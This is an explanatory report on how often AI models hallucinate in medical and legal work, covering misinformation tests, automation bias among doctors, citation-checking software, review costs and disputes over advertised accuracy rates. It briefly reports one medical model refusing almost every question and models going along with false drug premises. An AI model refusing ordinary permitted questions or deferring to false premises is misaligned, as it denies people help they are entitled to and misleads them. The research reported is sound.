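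False details do reach medical software by accident. One of the AI scribes described earlier recorded an inaudible answer as an aspirin allergy. Accidental errors like this may even be harder to catch than Omar's. A model can flag a disease it has never encountered, but aspirin allergy is common, and a model that later read the note would find nothing in it to show that this patient doesn't have one.

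In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar and another group of colleagues tested models on more realistic falsehoods. They added one bad recommendation, such as telling patients with a bleeding, inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, to real hospital discharge notes. They also used invented cases and health myths from Reddit. *Large language models and misinformation*, a *Lancet* commentary reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, gives the study's size as 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, mentions only nine models and "more than a million prompts".

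Dennstädt and colleagues report in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted 46.1% of the falsehoods in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. They attribute the difference to the authority of clinical language. That is probably part of the reason, because the models were more likely to accept a false claim when told that a senior clinician agreed with it. But the falsehoods also differed. Popular Reddit myths have usually attracted rebuttals that end up in the training text, whereas doctors invented the false recommendations in the discharge notes for the experiment, so nobody had rebutted them.

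GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the falsehoods in the *Lancet Digital Health* study, compared with 53% in the earlier one. The gap reflects the different tasks. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study the model had to judge whether a recommendation was false, whereas in the earlier test it had to interpret a case and notice the problem unprompted. Most clinical software also has to notice problems unprompted, so the higher rate is the better warning. The medical model MediPhi accepted none of the falsehoods, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

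A model sometimes goes along with an error even when it has the information to detect it. *When helpfulness backfires* tested five models with requests that wrongly treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. The models complied up to 100% of the time. They rejected more of these requests when told that they could refuse and should recall the facts first. Further training also increased rejections.

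### What members of the public do with the answers

All these tests measure only the model's reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested people using the models, recruiting 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a made-up case of illness, chose the care they would need on a five-step scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they were worried about. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's.

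Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care. Four others listed the relevant conditions, and a participant needed to name only one of them. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and had GPT-4o play the patient in a simulated version of the experiment.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
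| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participant using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the participants with chatbots. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs, which implies that a little under half of the control group named one.

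The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of cases when talking with participants, compared with 95% when given the full text. Participants often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete, and only seven of those participants added more information later. Many participants also failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The share of correct conditions in participants' final lists was only slightly higher, at 38.7%.

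The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The comparison with the models alone is somewhat unfair to the participants, because the models received a tidy description written by doctors, which real patients don't have. People who are actually ill might describe their symptoms more fully than volunteers paid £2.25, or less fully because they are frightened. The data are from August to October 2024, so the results don't show how people do with current models, which may be better at asking for missing details.

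Bean and colleagues show that exam scores are a bad guide to how people will do when they use a model. They tested the same models on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The simulated patients were little better as a guide, because their results were only weakly related to real participants' choices of care and unrelated to the conditions those participants named.

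OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health may fail to send people to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. The researchers typed in the cases themselves, so their results leave out the accuracy lost when people and chatbots interact, which Bean and colleagues measured.

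### What doctors do with them

The evidence is better for doctors. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. They wrote two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they chose. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI.

The doctors still did worse than many of the models did alone. Those who used a chatbot exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4. Part of the gap may come from the marking, since a doctor who left out a follow-up visit because it seemed too obvious to write down lost points, although the instructions did ask for complete plans.

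The largest study with real patients covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. It tested AI Consult, a tool that checks the record while the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician decides how to respond. OpenAI worked with Penda on the study and supplied the model, GPT-4o. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those who did not. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better.

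Penda had worked towards this for years. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an early system of fixed reminders that could not handle the variety of cases, followed by a first language-model assistant. The assistant brought some improvements, but Penda still had to find a way to interrupt clinicians at the right moments without tiring them with alerts, and to persuade them to use it. The 16% therefore reflects the combined effect of the model, the warning signals and the effort to persuade clinicians to use the assistant. A clinic that bought only the model might see a much smaller effect.

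### Matching the test to the decision

A hospital choosing software to summarise referral letters should give most weight to tests that plant false statements in the text, because the letters will contain other people's mistakes. It can estimate how often the software will fail on a serious error by having a doctor check a sample of letters, then multiplying the share that contain such an error by the model's failure rate on those tests.

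A test that asks ordinary questions and grades the answers for harm, including harm from omissions, suits software whose advice somebody may follow as written. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot is an obvious candidate, since no doctor approves each renewal after the early reviews end. If a doctor will read the advice first, the test is still useful for comparing products, but it doesn't measure whether the doctor will notice what is missing.

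Only a trial with the intended users can show that a system makes care safer, and a trial of one group is weak evidence about another. Penda's results don't justify giving the same model to patients at home, nor do the failures that Bean and colleagues found justify keeping it from clinicians. Trials are slow, however. Bean and colleagues published 16 months after their last participant finished, and by then newer models had overtaken all three that they had tested. A hospital that can't wait could copy Wu's design on a smaller scale, with a few dozen of its own doctors, past cases and the version of the software it intends to buy.

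## How many errors human and automated checking catches

People usually respond to a hallucination rate by saying that a professional will check the output before anyone relies on it. The strength of that response depends on the share of errors that checkers catch, which researchers usually measure by planting errors and seeing who notices them.

### Doctors shown wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to judge its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the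 researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first group's first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases with them. On that estimate, the flawed advice led them to miss nearly a third of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

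The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may have come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second. However, NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Some of the rest may have avoided the errors because they didn't read them.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4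 to 13.9. The traffic light is an automated check, and it may work better on planted errors than on natural ones, because the other models can make the same natural mistakes as ChatGPT.

### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether links to sources make AI answers easier to check. In their study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from a search-based system running on Llama 4 Scout, judged whether its cited sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

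The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the system. But in 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. The physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these, or 65%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no citation supported the system's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so a physician who was already half persuaded may have read the source more generously. Conditions were also more favourable than in ordinary practice, since everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Still, the result counts against relying on links alone to catch misgrounding, because the reader has to recognise that a relevant-looking source doesn't support the answer.

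Explanations don't seem to solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Some published rates of automation bias look much lower, mainly because they use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include every assessment in which the advice was right. A detection rate should be divided by the number of wrong recommendations only, as in the two-thirds of correct answers that the dermatologists kept. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but appeared to make the resulting mistakes larger.

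### Are rare errors harder to catch?

People who worry about very accurate systems often argue that reviewers will stop paying attention, so that a lawyer who has checked 200 good citations in a row is more likely to miss a bad one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which attributes over-reliance on automation in aviation, medicine and the military to how people allocate limited attention. This explanation makes the argument plausible but doesn't establish how large the effect is.

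The best measurements come from people searching images. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. In a 2013 study of breast-cancer screening by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a test set where half the cases were positive, and 30% when the same cases were slipped into their ordinary work, where cancer is rare.

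That is good evidence for visual search but only indirect evidence for checking text. None of the AI trials above varied how often the advice was wrong. The closest figure comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%, and pathologists harmfully adopted its error in 12 of those 120. At one in ten, they did better than the dermatologists, who saw errors much more often. But this is only weak evidence against the argument, because the tasks were very different and some of the pathologists may have been wrong in those 120 readings even without the AI.

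If the effect does carry over, the trials overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice, because half of the AI's recommendations may be wrong in a trial but very few in a clinic. Reviewers would still miss fewer errors in total with a more accurate system, though they would miss a larger share of them. At the rates in Wolfe's experiment, they would miss 35 errors if 500 of 1,000 items were wrong, and three if ten were wrong.

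For citations, the greater danger is probably that a lawyer stops looking cases up, rather than that they look up a false case and fail to notice. A firm can address this by requiring lawyers to record a lookup for each citation, whether or not they suspect an error.

### Law students with AI tools

Among legal trials, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the errors that remain after review. Each of its 127 law students did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). The tasks included drafting a contract, a memo and an email to a client.

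The researchers found three hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI, four in the work done without AI, and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. If every student finished, each condition produced 254 assignments, and the rates were about one hallucination per 85 assignments with Vincent AI, one per 64 without AI, and one per 23 with o1-preview.

In its press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025), vLex says that its product Vincent AI hallucinates "even less than human researchers". The difference between three hallucinations and four is no evidence of that. Even the difference between 11 and three is weaker evidence than it looks, since two equally reliable tools would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 17, and more often if several hallucinations came from the same student. The result does support the weaker claim that a tool with a legal database need not add errors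 to the finished work.

The hallucination counts don't yield a detection rate because they cover the work students handed in, not the tools' original output. Vincent AI may have produced few hallucinations, or the students may have removed many. The same goes for o1-preview.

### Where review has worked

Hospitals had to catch errors in machine-transcribed notes long before AI scribes. Doctors dictated notes, speech recognition software transcribed them, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) compared 217 such notes from 2016 with the original recordings at each stage.

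| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the doctors then halved what was left, bringing the total removed to more than 95%. The doctors had the harder job because the transcriptionists had already fixed the obvious mistakes. One doctor dictated oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

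The checking delayed the notes. Dictation took under six minutes on average, the corrected text came back a median of one hour later, and the doctor signed it a median of 23 hours after that. These times include waiting, so they are a poor measure of the hours of work.

This is the strongest evidence that review can work, but review was easier here than it is with an AI scribe. The transcriptionists had the recording, correcting was their whole job, and many of the errors were obvious nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial". An AI scribe writes fluent sentences, and the doctor usually has to check them alone. *For the record*, a review of scribes, adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing.

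Doctors catch some fabricated details in fluent AI drafts. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians worked from that draft, and five removed the error, while the least experienced left it in.

The best recent legal evidence comes from the review of default judgments. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, after checking that the papers meet the legal requirements. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of about 90 sampled requests had defects that should have prevented judgment, and that the court had rejected none of the six.

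Worledge and colleagues built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks each requirement. The model extracts quotations from the case file, and a program confirms that they appear there before the model writes a recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, allowing ten minutes per case. Students who used it were, on average, 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging each requirement, and they worked 26% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

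The students' check differed from the citation check in dermatology, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. A student can confirm the date of a debtor's last payment by reading the highlighted line, while a doctor has to interpret a textbook passage to decide whether it supports a diagnosis. Review works best where confirming an answer is much quicker than finding it and the source leaves little to interpret. However, the students were new to the task and had more time than court staff get.

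### Software that checks citations

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could check legal texts for errors. Their data set has 1,000 short excerpts from real appeal briefs and 300 short, model-written statements of what a case decided. They planted errors in half of the excerpts and ran the checkers on 390 of the 1,300 texts. The best-known result is for GPT-5, which could search the web and CourtListener.

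Three measures describe a checker. Recall is the share of real errors that it flags, which is the detection rate under another name. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-5's recall was 84.4% and its F1 score 55.0%. Those two figures are enough to work out its precision:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) = 41%

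So for every 100 planted errors, GPT-5 found 84 and also raised about 123 false alarms. Without search tools it found only 58.

Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, running Claude Opus 4.8. It had the best F1 score, 68.8%, because its precision was 76.1%. It found 63 of every 100 errors, with about 20 false alarms. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a false alarm takes a lawyer a few minutes to check, while a missed fabrication can do far more harm. The checker with the lower F1 score may therefore be better for a court filing.

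| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |

GPT-5 found every non-existent or mismatched case, the errors that have most often embarrassed lawyers. The test included only about 100 of these, so the true miss rate could be as high as 3%. GPT-5 missed one in six misrepresentations.

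Part of the problem is that many page numbers are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis. About a fifth of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The test also included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. A tenant without a lawyer who relies on a free checker will therefore get more false alarms than a firm whose software can search a paid database. Canada has less of this problem because a free public database covers nearly all decisions since 2001.

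### Why precision falls in an ordinary brief

About a quarter of the citations in the data set contained an error. Most real briefs have far fewer errors, so the tools' precision would be lower on them. Based on the totals, GPT-5 raised roughly 40 false alarms per 100 correct citations, and Claude Code raised about six. These estimates are rough because the software flags passages, and one citation can have several.

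If those rates held for briefs in which 1.23% of citations were false, the lowest rate that Liu and colleagues measured for ChatGPT, only about one in 39 of GPT-5's flags would be a real error, and one in nine of Claude Code's. Precision matters in practice, even when recall matters more in theory, because a lawyer who has dismissed 30 false alarms may well dismiss the real error too.

Real briefs are also much longer than the excerpts, half of which had two citations or fewer. GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the texts. More than a third of the misses that Liu and colleagues examined happened because it ran out of steps before checking the citation. A higher limit should help, but it would cost more.

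Narrower checks can be much more reliable. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, wrote a short program that tests whether a web link works and, if it doesn't, whether an internet archive ever held the page. When models could run the program while answering, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. It also doesn't check whether a working page supports the claim.

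### The hours it takes

Suppose a firm uses AI to draft 100 briefs with 30 citations each. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, 197 of the 3,000 citations would be false. If each brief used to take ten hours and AI saves a quarter of that time, the firm saves 250 hours in all. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that Vincent AI saved 14–37% of the time on five of the six tasks in the student trial, a range that includes the quarter used here. The checking times and human detection rates below are assumptions.

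| Check | Hours of checking | Share caught | False citations left | Hours still saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 197 | 250 |
| Skim, one minute per citation | 50 | 50% | 99 | 200 |
| Look up only what GPT-5 flags, five minutes each | 110 | 90% | 20 | 140 |
| Look up every citation, five minutes each | 250 | 90% | 20 | 0 |
| Two people look up every citation | 500 | 99% | 2 | −250 |

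Looking up every citation once uses up all the time saved, and about 18% of the briefs would still contain a false citation if the remaining errors were independent. The break-even checking time per citation is the total time saved divided by the number of citations. For these briefs, it is 150 minutes ÷ 30, or five minutes. With 87 citations, the average in the appeal briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, it falls to about 1.7 minutes.

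Checking only the flagged citations takes less work, but the unflagged ones could still include misquotations and misrepresentations. The table doesn't count these errors, only cases that don't exist or don't match their reference. Courts also expect lawyers to verify every citation. The software is more useful as an extra check after the lawyer's own, provided the two tend to miss different errors.

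The example is somewhat unfair to AI, because a lawyer who writes a brief by hand also has to read the cases, and the students' time savings already include whatever checking they did. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* says that with linked sources a lawyer can often review an authority in "seconds per claim", but Clio sells Vincent and gives no measurements. At 30 seconds each, the 3,000 citations would take only 25 hours to check. In 30 seconds a lawyer can see that a case exists, and sometimes find a quotation, but can rarely decide whether the case supports the argument.

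Medicine has the same trade-off. *AI Consilium* describes a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. For AI scribes, *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At 20 patients a day that is 90 minutes, so the scribe saves time only if writing the notes from scratch would take longer. A doctor who has only one minute per note should probably use it to check the allergies, medicines and any examination findings, because an error there can injure the patient and a later reader is unlikely to question it.

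## Stating a hallucination rate so that it can be used

A doctor who has one minute to check an AI scribe's note can use that minute well only if the scribe's maker has explained which errors the software makes and how often. "99% accurate" provides neither, because it could refer to sentences or whole notes, an easy test or a hard one, and unedited drafts or drafts that somebody had already corrected.

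A stated hallucination rate is usable if a clinic or law firm that did not run the test can put it into the expected-loss formula for its own work. This requires eight pieces of information, which the table gives for an imaginary AI scribe.

| What to state | Imaginary AI scribe advertised as "99% accurate" |
|---|---|
| Task | Drafting notes of routine adult GP appointments from audio, in English |
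| Model and date | Version 4.2, October 2026 |
| Definition of error | A statement that the recording does not support, with omissions counted separately |
| Unit of count | Sentences and whole notes |
| Reference source | The recordings, checked by two doctors who do not work for the maker |
| Severity | Serious if the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment |
| Sample size and interval | 200 notes containing 6,000 sentences, with 95% intervals |
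| Before or after review | Before any doctor corrected the drafts |

The two doctors found 60 unsupported sentences among the 6,000, which is how the maker arrived at 99%. With the other results of this imaginary test, a usable version of the claim would read:

> In October 2026 two independent doctors compared 200 uncorrected draft notes of adult GP appointments with the recordings. Out of every 100 notes, 22 contained something the recording did not support (95% interval: 17 to 28), and 3 contained an unsupported statement that could have changed the patient's care (1 to 6). Separately, 15 in every 100 left out something the doctors thought the note needed (11 to 21). We did not test hospital visits, children or appointments with an interpreter.

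Both versions describe the same product. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day can calculate from the second version to expect four or five drafts a day with an unsupported statement, and about three a week with a serious one.

Leaving out the last item in the table can cause a bad mistake. Suppose the maker's staff correct the drafts first, and the rate of serious errors after their corrections is 3 in 100. A hospital that assumes its doctors will catch 90% of these errors would expect 3 in 1,000 to get through. But the maker's staff have probably already removed the obvious errors, so the hospital's doctors will catch a smaller share of the rest.

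Counts such as "22 out of every 100 notes" are natural frequencies, a format that Gerd Gigerenzer has long recommended to doctors. In 2007 he and his colleagues asked 160 gynaecologists how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. The question gave the disease's frequency and the test's error rates as percentages. Only 21% chose the right answer, which was about one in ten. After a training session on turning the percentages into numbers of women, 87% did. The doctors learned a method as well as a format, so changing the wording alone would probably help less.

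### What a clean test proves

A vendor whose test found no errors will be tempted to report a rate of zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

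p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule gives the earlier upper limits of 6% for fifty contract summaries and 1.2% for 250 prescription renewals. Supporting a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free cases, and supporting 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. With one error in the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

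When a test does find errors, the result needs an interval. Edwin Wilson's formula from 1927 works well for small error rates. With a measured rate p, n questions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a test of 200 questions, roughly the size of the best-known tests of legal software, it gives these results:

| Wrong answers out of 200 | Measured error rate | 95% interval |
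|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 10 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 40 | 20% | 15.0% to 26.1% |

The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would give the first row an interval of −0.4% to 2.4%, but an error rate cannot be negative.

A score of 99% on 200 questions is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 96.4% to 99.7%. A test this small is also a poor way to compare two good products. If one system's true error rate is 1% and another's is 2%, the worse one will score at least as well more than a quarter of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take about 2,300 questions for each.

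These intervals account only for chance in which questions were selected, not for marking errors or for questions that don't resemble the buyer's work. They are also too narrow if a vendor treats claims from the same answer as independent. Suppose a test has 200 answers with 15 claims each, and errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.1. The 3,000 claims then carry only as much information as 3,000 / (1 + (15 − 1) × 0.1) = 1,250 independent ones.

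### Advertising without a number

Some vendors promise accuracy without giving a rate. Magesh and colleagues found that in 2023 Casetext wrote of "eliminating" hallucinations and Thomson Reuters said it could "avoid" them, while LexisNexis made the "hallucination-free" claim described earlier.

"Avoid" is the vaguest of the three words. A test result could contradict the other two promises but not this one, because a tool that hallucinates on a third of questions has still avoided hallucinating on the rest.

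Regulators can act against such claims under ordinary advertising law. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against DoNotPay, which sold a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

The number also has to come from the right test. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, whose software was supposed to identify AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the company had built the underlying model to classify academic writing but sold the product for all kinds of text, and that its accuracy on general text was 53%. Random guessing would get 50%. Workado's 98% claim left out the part of the template that specifies the task.

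### One severe hallucination in 100,000

An instructive dispute over a published rate involves Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two figures are equal, although "critical" and "severe" sound like different grades of error.

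In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement and said in a press release that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the software. The agreement is milder than the press release. It imposes no fine, and in it Pieces denies any wrongdoing and denies that it misstated its hallucination rate.

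For five years, Pieces must clearly disclose what any accuracy metric in its advertising means and how it calculated the figure. It must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used in training, what its products are for, what their known limitations are, and which misuses could make errors or injuries more likely. The state can end the agreement after one year if Pieces asks.

The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* includes a reply from the company, Pieces, which "believes strongly" that it stated its hallucination rate accurately. Pieces accused Attorney General Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement, which it said does not mention the safety of its products. Pieces also said it had developed its own scale for the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries because the industry had no common one.

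Paxton gave no error rate of his own, so the settlement doesn't prove that the advertised one was wrong. Pieces has a fair point about the missing scale, but a company that invents its own scale has more reason to print the definition of "severe" next to the number, which is roughly what Pieces agreed to do.

Even with a definition, a rate this low is very hard to support. By the rule of three, Pieces would need about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe hallucination. It had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, but reading 300,000 of them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of one person's full-time work. Software could do the reading, but the claim would then depend on how much the software misses. If it finds only half of severe hallucinations, 300,000 clean results support a rate of 1 in 50,000.

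Readers also have to guess what the 100,000 in the advertised rate refers to. If the unit is a summary, 5.4 million summaries would contain up to 54 severe hallucinations. If the unit is a sentence, and each summary has 30 sentences, the same summaries could contain up to 1,620.

### What the AI laboratories report

Developers of the underlying models publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release. The hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), like the one in the GPT-5.6 card, uses conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI also measures how often the new model repeats the flagged error. OpenAI reports that Astra, released in September 2026, made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October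 for GPT-6.1 Terra, also has a section on flagged conversations.

OpenAI warns that error rates in the flagged conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use, but that warning is easily lost. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's "hallucination rate also fell from 12.2% to 4.2%". Those figures seem likely to come from the flagged conversations. If they do, a reader who concludes that one ChatGPT answer in 24 contains an error has probably overestimated the rate.

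Testing on flagged conversations can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, independently of each other. On a set of only the old model's failures, the new model would be wrong about 10% of the time and look like a large improvement. OpenAI's set draws on several earlier models, which should weaken this effect but not remove it. The test is better suited to checking whether OpenAI has fixed known mistakes than to measuring overall progress.

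Different cards can also give different rates for the same model. Aigazine reports that in the GPT-5.2 card, the reasoning version of GPT-5 got 1.1% of claims wrong, down from 4.5% in OpenAI's earlier chart, but made a major error in 7.3% of responses, up from 4.8%. The test conversations, the grading or the model itself must have changed. OpenAI notes in the Astra card that its comparison figures may come from later versions of older models.

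OpenAI also advertises relative improvements. QuHarrison (2026), in *OpenAI claims ChatGPT’s new default model hallucinates way less*, reports the company's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant produces 52.5% fewer hallucinations on high-stakes topics such as medicine and law. That could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 1% to 0.475%, so a lawyer can't calculate an expected loss from the percentage alone.

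Users' complaints have the same gap. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026. The next day the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that the model had excellent benchmark scores, but that developers complained of more hallucinations, among other things. Early impressions like these are a reason to test the new model before switching, but they can't establish how often it errs.

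Published scores can also change. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, the medical test, because it had run the original evaluation with the wrong configuration. The corrected score on the version for clinicians is 68.2, or 64.7 after a penalty of 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI applies the penalty because longer answers have more chances to earn marks. A hospital quoting such a score should give the dates of both the figure and the model, and say whether the score includes the penalty.

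### Three hallucination rates from one result

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, separates wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a deliberately hard test in 12 languages, with questions from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. The model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and was unsure about 55.2%, which leaves 32.7% right. Those figures yield three different rates:

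| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12.1 ÷ 100 | 12% |
| Questions the model answered | 12.1 ÷ (12.1 + 32.7) | 27% |
| Questions it did not get right | 12.1 ÷ (12.1 + 55.2) | 18% |

Someone reading an answer needs the 27% rate, because the model has already answered instead of declining. The 12% rate is more useful for estimating how many wrong answers a firm will receive in a month.

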